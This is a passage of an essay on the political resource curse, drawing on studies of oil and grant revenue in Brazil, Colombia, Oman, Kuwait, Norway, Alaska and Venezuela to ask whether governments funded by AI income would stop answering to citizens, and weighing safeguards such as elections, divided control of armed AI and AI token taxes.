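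In 2013 Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini, Roberto Perotti and Guido Tabellini published *The Political Resource Curse*, a study of Brazilian municipalities. They studied federal grants rather than oil revenue. A municipality's grant depends on its population and jumps at fixed thresholds, the first of which was 10,188 people. A town with 10,200 residents therefore gets a larger grant than one with 10,150, though the two should otherwise be much alike. Comparing towns just above and just below a threshold is called a regression discontinuity design.

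The researchers measured corruption using federal audits of randomly chosen municipalities. A 10 percent increase in grants raised the share of municipalities with any corruption by about 5 percentage points, and the share with serious violations by about 7. With larger grants, sitting mayors also faced less educated challengers and were about 4 percentage points more likely to win reelection.

Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters don't know exactly how much money the town has. When the budget grows, a mayor can steal more and still deliver the services voters expect. The prospect of stealing also attracts worse candidates, who are easier for the mayor to beat. In this model, accountability gets worse even though the mayor needs votes just as much as before.

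In a 2013 paper, Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied oil money in Brazil, where municipalities near offshore oil fields receive royalties from the national oil company, Petrobras. Offshore drilling had no detectable effect on the rest of the local economy, so it affected these municipalities mainly through their budgets. Those with more oil reported spending more on a range of public services. But household surveys and other records showed that services, infrastructure and incomes improved much less than the spending should have allowed, if at all.

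Some of the money seems to have been stolen. Caselli and Michaels used news reports and federal police data to show that mayors faced more allegations of illegal activity where oil revenues were very large. Some of the rest may have been wasted, since a small town may not be able to spend a sudden fortune well.

Neither Brazilian study compares oil money with the same amount of tax, so the problem could be large budgets of any kind. Luis Martínez made that comparison for Colombia in a 2023 paper. Changes in the oil price altered how much municipalities received in royalties. Their property tax revenue rose when officials updated the land registry, which raised the taxable value of homes and land. Martínez used the timing of these updates to see what happened when a town collected more tax from its own residents.

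Extra property tax revenue improved local services, including education, health and water, much more than the same amount of extra royalties did. When royalties rose, local officials were also more likely to face punishment for misconduct. This is the best evidence that the source of a government's money matters as well as the amount, but it doesn't fully explain why. Residents may watch their own taxes more closely, or may know more about them than about royalties. Royalties also rise and fall with the oil price, which makes it harder to plan a school or a water system.

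### Do taxpayers demand more?

Local studies show what officials did with the money, but not whether taxpayers had demanded anything. Experiments can test that part of the theory directly.

In Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the provincial government sent collectors door to door to register properties and ask for a tax. Most residents had never been asked to pay a formal tax before. Jonathan Weigel worked with the government to randomly choose which of 356 neighborhoods the collectors would visit, and reported the results in 2020.

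In the neighborhoods tax collectors visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. Residents of the visited neighborhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a government town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government's work, an increase of 31 percent. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income, so it showed more commitment than a polite answer to a survey would.

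But most residents of these neighborhoods didn't pay the tax. More than four in ten payers would have had to start participating because of it to account for the whole increase in participation. Weigel found that residents of taxed neighborhoods thought the government had more revenue, lost less of it to theft and had a greater duty to provide public services. Some may have decided that complaining to the government was worthwhile once it had shown it could send collectors to every house.

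In Laura Paler's 2013 experiment in a district of Java, Indonesia, an exercise led some participants to think of the public budget as taxes, while others thought of it as a windfall. The tax group was more interested in monitoring the budget and more willing to take political action against the incumbent district head. Paler also found that information about government spending could prompt people to act even when the money was a windfall. A lack of information may therefore explain some of the apathy that scholars attribute to oil.

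Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Stephen Knack got a different result in Ghana and Uganda in 2019. They told people about public money from oil, foreign aid or taxes, and gave them chances to demand that the government use it properly. People were about equally willing to make these demands whatever the source of the money.

The experiments may disagree because people react differently to paying a tax than to hearing about one. In Kananga, a collector came to the door, while in Ghana and Uganda the researchers only described where the money came from. Much of the tax people pay in poor countries is also hidden in the price of goods. Lucy Martin found in laboratory games in Uganda that players were more willing to punish a leader who took too much from a common fund if the money had first been their own.

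People may also feel that oil belongs to them. Members of the Ghana and Uganda team later argued that this sense of ownership makes people demand accountability, and that taxes are only one source of that feeling. Ghanaians who see the oil under their seabed as the nation's property have a reason to ask where the money went. It is much less clear whether people would feel the same about a private AI company's profits.

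None of these experiments measured bargaining power. A full town hall shows that residents want a say, but the governor can still ignore them. In Kananga, the government kept operating even though nearly nine in ten property owners didn't pay the tax when asked.

### Evidence about revenue and evidence about work

Premise 3 is that people's leverage is a main reason governments answer to them. The experiments give mixed support to one part of this premise, the idea that taxation makes people ask for more from government. Martínez's results support another part, since Colombian towns served residents better with money the residents had paid. None of these studies can show that taxes were a main reason for the rise of democracy in Europe, though Weigel's does test a mechanism that many historians believe in.

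The support for premise 5 depends on how much decay is meant. Cross-country studies suggest that oil income has helped some autocracies survive since the 1970s, though Waldner and Smith's correction casts doubt on even this finding. There is very little evidence that oil income has brought down established democracies. The Brazilian studies show that democracies can suffer in lesser ways, with more corruption and weaker challengers. But the towns in those studies were part of a country that depended on its taxpayers, and federal auditors and police uncovered much of the wrongdoing. A national government living on AI income would have no higher government to audit it.

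These studies are also almost entirely about money, whereas the argument about AI is about work as well. Ross's 2001 paper offers one hint about work, because it found that exports of oil and other minerals were associated with less democracy but exports of food and other crops were not. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, so governments that depend on farm exports need more of their citizens to work. But farming also earns little rent, and most of its income goes to private farmers and traders, so the result can't show that the need for labor protects democracy.

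*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2018) lists lower female employment among the apparent effects of resource wealth. Ross had argued in 2008 that this reduces women's political influence. Oil booms can raise wages and prices until export clothing factories, which employ many women in poor countries, can't compete. Women in Morocco and Tunisia, which had such factories, gained more political influence than women in oil-rich Algeria. In Ross's account, working outside the home brought women into contact with one another and made it easier for them to organize.

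The political scientist Pippa Norris replied that culture and religion explain women's position better than oil does. If Ross is right, however, losing paid work can weaken people's political influence even in a country that has become richer, partly by keeping them from meeting and organizing. That is a separate loss from losing the power to stop production.

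## Why some oil states served their people and others did not

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Yet by 2010 a child born in Equatorial Guinea was about twelve times as likely to die young as one born in Oman. Both countries were autocracies, and neither government relied much on taxing its people, so Oman's rulers must have had some other reason to look after their people.

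### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Both countries were desperately poor when their long-serving rulers took power, Sultan Qaboos in 1970 and Teodoro Obiang in 1979. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, give these figures for deaths per thousand births:

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

The Omani figures are labeled child mortality and the others infant mortality, so they may cover different ages, but that couldn't explain so large a gap.

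Equatorial Guinea has the abject poverty that Irwin and colleagues wrongly attributed to most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia. The president's small circle controls the oil money, and the state barely exists outside the security services.

The comparison makes Oman look a little too good. Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea's boom began in the mid-1990s, so Oman had almost thirty more years to build clinics. The two countries also differ in climate, disease and colonial history. Simon Lermen, a reader, told Drago and Laine that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to compare, and he could fairly say the same of Oman and Equatorial Guinea.

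Comparing Oman before and after July 1970 avoids much of this problem, because the country got a new ruler and a new policy that month while its people and climate stayed the same.

### Why Oman started building schools

Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, had oil money and spent very little of it on his people. In the 1968 budget, 75 percent went to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. Said feared an educated public. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

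Rebels had been fighting the sultan in the southern region of Dhofar since 1965. They complained above all that Oman remained undeveloped while its oil income grew and its neighbors got richer. In 1968 the movement became openly Marxist and set out to overthrow monarchies across the Gulf. In 1969 a second group began organizing young people in the rest of Oman. After it attacked the armed forces there in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

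Qaboos announced new schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Oman had 750 pupils in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. The number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the army. In 1975, the army and the other security forces still received 45 percent of a much larger budget. By 1976 the government had defeated the rebels.

The revolt wasn't the only cause, since oil income was growing quickly in these years and British advisers had long been urging development. But Said had the same advisers and ignored them. According to the diplomatic records that Eibl and Hertog used, Qaboos thought rapid development was essential to keeping his throne.

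Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to keep most of the money for a small circle unless they face an organized movement with mass support that wants to take over the central government. Paying off rivals inside the palace costs less than providing public services to everyone. Separatists want their own state, so better hospitals are unlikely to satisfy them.

A simplified example shows how the size of a ruler's oil income can determine whether public spending pays off for the ruler. Suppose a ruler with an income of 600 has a 15 percent chance each year of losing it all to a revolt, and spending 50 on schools and clinics would cut that chance to 3 percent. The spending would raise the amount the ruler can expect to keep from 510 (85 percent of 600) to about 534 (97 percent of 550). For a ruler with an income of only 300, the same spending would lower that amount from 255 to about 243.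 If nobody is planning a revolt, neither ruler gains from the spending.

### Threats of revolt in other countries

Eibl and Hertog tested the idea on countries around the world by comparing each country where a movement of this kind appeared with a synthetic control made from countries without such a movement. In oil-rich states that had these movements, secondary school enrollment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than it would otherwise have been. Access to schooling and health care also became more equal. Similar threats brought no consistent improvement in states without much oil, and neither did separatist movements in oil states.

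The enrollment result comes from only nine oil-rich countries. Eibl and Hertog got similar results when they left out the Middle East and North Africa, so the results don't depend on the Gulf monarchies alone. They found the effect only for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but they had few other movements to study. Countries where revolts break out may also have already had an unusually strong opposition or an unusually nervous ruler, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

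These results weaken premise 3, the claim that governments answer to people mainly because they need them. The sultan of Oman could sell oil without most Omanis, but they got schools because they could threaten his rule. Their gains were limited, however. The sultan gave them clinics without giving up control of the state, and in every group of countries Eibl and Hertog studied, governments used more violence after such threats appeared.

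Small concessions can also backfire. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) argues that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it. One plausible reason is that a small share gives opponents money to organize but leaves most of the wealth in the capital for them to fight over.

### Welfare without much say in the Gulf

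Eibl writes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that the oil-rich Arab Gulf states all built generous welfare systems. They could afford to because their populations were small. An oil income of $10 billion a year comes to $10,000 each for a million citizens but $50 each for 200 million, roughly Nigeria's population. The Gulf systems mainly serve citizens, not the migrants who do most of the private-sector work.

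When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Gulf rulers spent more. Sultan Qaboos of Oman promised 50,000 new jobs and a monthly payment to people looking for work, and Saudi Arabia announced packages worth about $130 billion. Citizens still gained little say in government. Qatar held its first election for a national legislature in 2021, then abolished such elections by referendum in 2024.

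Kuwait was the exception for decades. Its National Assembly, first elected in 1963, could question ministers, vote them out and block laws. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) says it was long the most influential legislature in the Arab Gulf states. Kuwait was also one of the richest oil states, so oil money does not always free rulers from having to answer to their people.

The political scientist Michael Herb traces Kuwait's elected assembly to the threat from Iraq, which claimed Kuwait days after it became independent in 1961. The ruling family had little need of its citizens' taxes, but it needed them to be visibly loyal, and a constitution followed in 1962. The emir suspended the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and again in 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled family met leading Kuwaitis in the Saudi city of Jeddah and promised to restore the constitution. Voters elected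 a new assembly in 1992.

That threat faded after the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. On May 10, 2024, Emir Meshaal dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, according to International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024). The suspension was still in force in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The assembly lasted two decades after the threat faded, so the threat can't have been its only protection. Long quarrels between the assembly and the cabinet had also blocked economic reforms and reduced some of the assembly's public support.

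Former members of Kuwait's parliament are now being sentenced to prison. On September 5, 2026, the country's Court of Cassation issued final rulings in several cases over social media posts, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). Some of the accused had criticized a rule that required everyone to register their fingerprints and faces. Musallam al-Barrak, a well-known opposition politician, was sentenced to three years but was already abroad. Freedom House's *Kuwait* gives the country 7 points out of 40 for political rights.

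Losing a say in government can also put people's welfare at risk. By late 2025 Kuwait's government had revoked the citizenship of more than 50,000 people, about 3 percent of all Kuwaitis, who it said had obtained it illegally. Many of them became stateless. They were mostly women, according to *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2025*. In August 2026 the government approved amendments to take political rights from naturalized citizens and make it easier to revoke citizenship (The National, *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights*, 2026). A state that pays its citizens well can still revoke their citizenship, and without a parliament it is harder for them to object.

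### What Norway had before oil

When drillers found a large oil field off Norway in 1969, all adults had been able to vote for more than fifty years. To explain how Norway handled its oil, the economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, points to a stable democracy, a capable civil service with little corruption, sound courts and a press that watched the government. Norway also had experience managing profits from natural resources. When foreign companies were buying waterfalls to generate electricity early in the twentieth century, parliament responded with a law that would transfer private power plants to the state, free of charge, after 60 to 80 years.

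Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and owns stakes in many of the fields. The government puts its net oil income into a fund, created by law in 1990, which invests only abroad. Each year parliament decides how much to spend beyond what other taxes bring in, and the fund covers the difference. Under a guideline from 2001, this withdrawal should over time equal the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. If the fund earns that much, Norway can keep withdrawing at this rate indefinitely.

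Norway's oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is more than $2 trillion, the most of any sovereign wealth fund in the world (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter*, 2026), and about 3.9 million kroner per Norwegian. The rule, which uses the fund's expected return, would allow the government to spend about 660 billion kroner a year. It doesn't use the latest return because the fund's value can change too much in a short time. In the third quarter alone, it fell by slightly more than that annual amount.

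The rule is only a guideline, so no court would stop parliament from breaking it. It has lasted because the main parties support it and the accounts are public. The rule also allows governments to spend more in a bad year, as they did during the pandemic in 2020.

Holden doubts that countries in very different political circumstances could copy Norway. This is discouraging for Congo, but less so for the rich democracies that are likely to earn much of the income from AI, since many of them already have working courts and a free press. Norway suggests that a country with good institutions can keep them while receiving a great deal of rent.

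Norway's government still depends on its people's work, however, so the country doesn't show that democracy can survive without that dependence. About three-quarters of working-age Norwegians have jobs, and they pay income tax and a 25 percent sales tax on most goods. Oil money covers only about a quarter of the government's budget, so the government would lose most of its revenue if its people stopped cooperating. If everyone stopped working, a 3 percent withdrawal from the oil fund would give each person just under 120,000 kroner a year, or about $13,000, with nothing left for hospitals, schools or police.

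### Alaska's dividend

Alaska relieved its people of more taxes than Norway did. It repealed its state income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, and for decades oil funded most of its general budget. Alaskans still pay federal taxes.

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. Governor Jay Hammond hoped that people who received a check would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it. Some economists have proposed similar payments for oil states with weak governments, but Brookings' *Even a corrupt government may transfer resource revenues to citizens* raises the question of why elites who benefit from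 the money would hand it over.

The formula in Alaskan law is

dividend = ½ × 0.21 × (the fund's net income over five years) ÷ (number of eligible residents)

If the fund earned $20 billion over five years and 600,000 people qualified, 21 percent of the income would be $4.2 billion. Half of that, divided equally, would pay each person $3,500. Using five years of income keeps one bad year from wiping out the dividend.

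The payments don't seem to have stopped people from working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a synthetic control made from other states and found no effect on total employment. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. People who spend their dividends create some jobs in shops and restaurants, which may offset any tendency to work less. But a check of one or two thousand dollars a year can't replace a salary, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave if they could live on such payments.

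Hammond's plan worked for more than thirty years. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83 percent said no. Oil prices fell sharply in 2014, leaving a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, so each person got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017, ruling that the constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee the dividend, which the legislature has to approve each year.

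Lawmakers have mostly ignored the old formula since then. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature wouldn't pay for them. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much.

This is a worrying precedent for proposals to pay everyone a share of AI income. The dividend was cut even though it was popular, its recipients could vote, and the state still needed their work. The legislature could have brought back an income tax instead, which would have fallen mostly on high earners. The cut took the same amount from a child in a poor village as from an oil executive. The loss hurt the poor more, but the people who would have paid the tax had more influence over lawmakers.

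### Venezuela's forty years of oil-funded democracy

Alaska's politicians cut the dividend, but they couldn't spend the fund's principal without asking voters to change the constitution. Venezuela's oil savings had no such protection. In November 1998 the government created a stabilization fund to save money when oil prices were high and release it when they fell. Hugo Chávez became president three months later and soon changed the rules to let the government save less and spend the money more freely. The government later suspended deposits, and the balance fell from about $7 billion in 2001 to less than $1 billion in 2003. From 2005 much of the oil income went to a new development fund that the president controlled with little legislative oversight.

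Until then, Venezuela had been one of the best examples of a democracy funded by oil. After a dictator fell in 1958, the main parties agreed to respect election results and share government posts. They handed power to each other peacefully for forty years, while generals ruled much of South America. Oil supplied more than half of government revenue in most of those years, so the parties could offer unions jobs and the army new equipment while keeping taxes on business low. This fits Dunning's argument that oil can help democracy in unequal countries.

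The arrangement broke down after oil prices fell in the 1980s and money ran short. In 1989 the government raised fuel prices and bus fares. Riots followed, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. Army officers attempted two coups in 1992, the first led by Chávez. When Venezuelans elected him in 1998, oil was selling for around $10 a barrel.

In December 2002, managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company joined a strike to force Chávez out. Their position looked strong because they produced most of the country's export income, and oil output collapsed within weeks. But the army stayed loyal, the government kept some wells running with retired staff and employees who refused to strike, and the strike failed after about two months. Chávez dismissed around 18,000 people, close to half of the company's workforce, and filled many of their jobs with supporters. The company lost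 much of its expertise, but the government no longer had to worry about another strike there.

Oil prices then rose for most of a decade. Chávez spent heavily on clinics, food and schooling, and poverty fell by about half. He still needed votes, and he won most of the elections he faced. But he also took control of the courts and closed or bought off much of the critical press. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, lost the legislature to the opposition in 2015, and loyal judges then stripped it of its powers. By 2021 the economy had shrunk by about three-quarters. That year a survey by a Caracas university put more than three-quarters of the population in extreme poverty, so Irwin and colleagues were close to the truth about Venezuela.

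Venezuela only partly supports premise 5, that accountability decays once a government stops needing its people. Its democracy lasted for four decades on oil income and began to fail when that income fell, the opposite of what the premise implies. The parties of that period, like the shah of Iran, had relied on oil money for support and had few allies left once it ran short. The years after 2003 fit the premise better, because record oil income helped Chávez weaken every institution that could have checked him.

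### Could a revolt still win schools from a government with AI?

Drago and Laine know the Omani case and discuss Eibl and Hertog's findings in their essays. They argue that people couldn't rely on threats of revolt once AI can do their jobs, for three reasons: the government would still have an underlying incentive to neglect them, a ruler who had given in could later go back to repression, and advanced AI would make revolts much easier to detect and defeat.

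The first reason is correct, but a government may never act on an incentive if doing so is dangerous. Oman is evidence against the second. Its left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet it kept providing generous public services. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare programs are hard to withdraw because cutting them gives opponents something to organize around.

The third reason is the strongest, and it also weakens that defense of welfare. In the earlier example, a ruler with an income of 600 spent 50 on schools and clinics to cut the chance of a successful revolt from 15 to 3 percent. Suppose AI surveillance and armed drones could cut that chance to 1 percent at a cost of 10. The ruler could then expect to keep about 584 (99 percent of 590), compared with 534 from building schools and clinics. Adding schools and clinics as well would cost another 50 and save the ruler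 at most 6.

The example assumes that the surveillance works and that its operators stay loyal. The shah's secret police were feared, but they failed to save him. AI could also make welfare so cheap that a ruler would pay for it to avoid even a small risk. At a cost of 5, the schools would be worth adding if they removed nearly all of the remaining risk.

Drago and Laine conclude that an autocracy with this kind of AI would probably neglect its people, and that a country could avoid this only if it were already a democracy. Norway's history supports the advice to build strong institutions before the money arrives, though its institutions have never operated without people's work and taxes.

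## Which safeguards could outlast the dependence

If Norway's parliament drained the oil fund, voters could elect a new parliament, and a government that ignored the vote would still need the work and taxes of the people it had cheated. A government living on AI income could also promise to share the money, but its people would have fewer ways to enforce that promise once it no longer needed anything from them.

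### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon described this difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so two countries should nearly always be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. But if one of them is growing stronger, it may later demand more, and no promise it makes today can stop it. The other country may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from fast shifts in power. The rising country can satisfy its rival with small concessions if power shifts slowly, but no concession is large enough once the shift exceeds what the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

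Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used similar reasoning in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). European elites who feared revolution could have promised the poor money, but the threat would have faded once the crowds went home. That made the promise no more reliable than the one to the soldiers in Ticchi and Vindigni's model, so the elites had to offer the vote instead. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites who face a constant threat don't need to give up power, because people can punish a broken promise at any time. Workers today are in roughly that position, since they can strike next year as easily as this year, but AI could make their threat temporary.

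Suppose people can enforce payments of 50 a year because a strike would cost the powerful at least that much. AI will soon make their work unnecessary, and then they will be able to enforce only 10, perhaps by rioting. The powerful offer them 40 a year forever if they let AI take over the work. People accept because they would no longer have to work for the money. Once AI has taken over, the powerful could save 30 a year by breaking the promise and paying only 10, so the promise holds only if breaking it costs them more than 30 a year.

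That cost can be a risk. A 20 percent chance each year of losing 200 counts as 40, which is enough, but a 10 percent chance counts as only 20. Small promises are easier to keep, since a promise of 15 needs a cost of just over 5.

The speed of the decline also matters. If people's leverage fell from 50 to 10 over ten years, by 4 a year, they could still enforce payments of 42 after two years. An early attempt to cut the payments would fail, and people would know to demand something more solid than a promise. If their leverage fell from 50 to 10 within a year, they would not learn that the promise was worthless until they had lost the means to object.

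Once people have no labor left to withhold, a safeguard can last only if someone has another way to impose serious consequences on whoever breaks it.

### Why rights might last anyway

Citizens can sometimes defend their rights just by agreeing on when to act. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast imagines a ruler who faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one. The ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. If both groups resisted, the ruler would fall, but neither wants to resist alone, and they may disagree about what counts as an abuse. A clear constitutional rule helps because everyone can see when the ruler has broken it and can expect others to respond. Weingast's example is England in 1688, when Whigs and Tories, who had long disagreed about the king's powers, united against James II and then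 wrote down limits for his successors.

Fearon makes a related argument about elections in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011). People may be unhappy with a government without knowing how many others feel the same. But everyone notices when a ruler cancels an election, so the cancellation can serve as a signal to protest.

South Korea came close to testing such a safeguard on December 3, 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The constitution lets a majority of the National Assembly end martial law, so lawmakers and protesters knew to go to the assembly building. Of the 300 members, 190 got inside and voted unanimously to end it, and Yoon complied within hours. Many of the soldiers ordered to seize the building moved slowly or avoided using force.

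Automation weakens this protection. Weingast's ruler falls because no ruler in the model can govern without the support of at least one group. A ruler with automated police and an automated economy might need neither group, and would then stay in power even if everyone agreed that the ruler had broken the constitution. In Seoul, the soldiers' reluctance mattered as well as the crowd and the clear rule.

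Rights may also last because powerful people need law among themselves. Companies want courts to settle their disputes, and politicians want protection for when they lose office. *Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009) argues that the rule of law began as law for elites and later spread to everyone else. But it doesn't have to spread. Venice's leading families began closing the Great Council to outsiders in 1297, and their descendants ran the republic for another five hundred years. It had working courts and tight limits on its head of state, but most Venetians had no vote. And if one company or government got far enough ahead with AI, it would have few equals and so less need for a shared legal system.

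Norms also restrain leaders to some extent. No law barred American presidents from serving a third term before 1951, yet none did until Franklin Roosevelt. When Roosevelt tried to add justices to the Supreme Court in 1937, his fellow Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, yet senators voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee. Some had tactical reasons, and many thought the plan was wrong. Norms like these depend on the people who hold office, and automation would leave fewer people in those roles. Developers can train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controls the training can undo it.

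Habit would probably protect people for a while once their labor was no longer needed, since most officials don't regularly reconsider whether to keep democracy. But nobody knows how long that protection would last, and it would be unwise to rely on it for a century.

### Strikes and labor law

Strikes can't outlast the dependence, because they work only when employers need the labor being withheld. Labor law has a better chance, because a court can fine a port for breaking a ban on automated cranes even if the port no longer needs dockworkers.

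A job that exists only because of a rule gives its holder no leverage. American railroads replaced steam engines with diesels, which had no fire to tend, but union agreements kept firemen in the cabs for decades. When the railroads eventually moved to get rid of them, the unions threatened a national strike. In August 1963 Congress blocked the strike and sent the dispute to arbitrators, who let the railroads eliminate about 90 percent of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The firemen had kept unnecessary jobs only because they and their allies could stop the trains, and Congress took that power away when they tried to use it.

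Labor law can still slow automation down, which is useful if people spend the extra years getting something more durable.

### Elections and courts

Voters can remove a government even if they have no jobs. Most politicians would lose a great deal if they were voted out, so working elections can protect almost any other promise a government makes.

Voters could also use elections to control the pace of automation. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, model a country in which households that live on wages want less automation than households that live on capital. Wealth is more concentrated than wages, so when each person has one vote, the country automates less than a free market would. When votes are proportional to wealth, it may automate too much. The gap between these two outcomes grows as wealth becomes more concentrated. In the model, under plausible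 conditions, the market also automates more than is best for society, so voters may be right to slow it down. But doing so would be risky if rival countries kept automating at full speed.

Elections and courts can't enforce their own results. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, despite a federal court order to admit them. The students began attending regularly after President Eisenhower sent about a thousand paratroopers. If Eisenhower had sided with the governor, the judges could have done very little. An election result also depends on someone being willing to remove an incumbent who loses and refuses to leave.

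### Divided control of armed and administrative AI

People would therefore be safer if no single person controlled the machines that carry out orders. Hadshar's proposal to give several branches of government the best AI would help, especially if their systems came from different developers. A country could also require two branches to approve any use of armed systems within its borders. It could split control of the software that pays benefits, assesses taxes and keeps the electoral roll, so that one agency runs it and another can inspect it and stop it.

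This arrangement passes the test better than any other, because nobody has to withhold labor to enforce it. An official who tried to take everything would face others who have their own machines, and might lose. In the example, even a one in five chance of losing 200 is enough to protect the promise of 40.

Existing controls on dangerous weapons are an imperfect model for preventing a coup. No officer at an American nuclear missile base can launch a missile alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The rule protects the chain of command from a rogue officer, while people who fear a coup also need protection from those at the top of the chain.

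Dividing armed force between rival groups can also lead to war. Sudan's ruler, Omar al-Bashir, built up a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to the army. The two joined in removing him in 2019, then went to war with each other in April 2023. The fighting has driven millions of people from their homes. Rival forces need an authority they both accept, and Sudan didn't have one.

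Rival agencies might also collude. Five agencies that keep one another in check could still agree to stop paying the public, since each would save money. Divided control and elections are therefore of little use without each other, because elections give each agency a reason to care what people think, and divided control keeps anyone from ignoring the results.

### Taxes on AI use

In August 2026 three Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. Large AI companies would pay the larger of 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The token measure would apply only when a company's tokens were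 worth more than one and a half times that revenue, for example because it sold them very cheaply.

The tax rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. The revenue would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Companies that run open-weight models would pay the tax themselves if they used the models to cut staff costs. A new company that had never employed anyone might avoid the tax, since it would have no staff costs to cut.

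Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots, and that Amodei suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, even though it would cost his own company money.

At the starting rate of 3 percent, the tax wouldn't pay for many jobs. The US workforce is about 170 million people, so each percentage point of unemployment is 1.7 million people. Employing that many at $50,000 each would cost $85 billion a year, and the tax would raise that much only if AI companies sold nearly $3 trillion of services a year. Even a 30 percent tax would require sales of almost $300 billion. Supporters can answer that mass unemployment would presumably come with enormous AI revenue. If the forecasts are wrong, the tax will raise little, but the country also won't need the jobs program.

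Collecting the tax would be difficult because outsiders can't easily check a company's token count, as Irwin and colleagues point out. Casar argues that AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, but a company could bill customers for too many tokens and report too few to the government. It could also secretly use a cheaper model, or generate hidden reasoning tokens that no auditor sees.

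Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies, which run many of the models, check the token counts in three stages. The cloud company would first try to verify the count from its own logs. If that failed, it would charge the tax on the average number of tokens for that type of model. Norway similarly sets an official oil price for tax purposes, so that companies can't avoid tax by selling cheaply to their own affiliates. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model. The researchers concede that only this last method would work today, and AI companies would resist it most because it exposes their trade secrets. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no cloud provider to check it, so they suggest an international registry of advanced chips.

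They also prefer a tax on tokens to a tax on computation. If a company learned to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, it would owe half as much computation tax but, in their view, the same token tax. This is true of a fixed charge per token. But they describe their tax as a percentage of the price, so if competition halved the price too, the tax revenue would also halve.

Many tax experts would rather tax profits and capital in general than AI specifically. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* cites Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, who think a special AI tax would slow adoption without raising much revenue. The left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants higher taxes on capital gains, and the Tax Foundation, which usually favors lower taxes, also thinks profits are a better target than data centers. They disagree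 about how much to tax, but they agree that AI doesn't need its own tax.

Each of these taxes would depend on a government willing to enforce it. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, but a government that had lost that incentive could repeal it. Under Casar's bill, repeal might not be necessary, because the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.

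Putting the money in a trust fund, as the bill does, adds less protection than the name suggests. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that people who had paid Social Security taxes for years had no contractual right to a pension. Congress could have cut pensions at any time since, but it has mostly left them alone because retired people vote.

### Public funds and dividends

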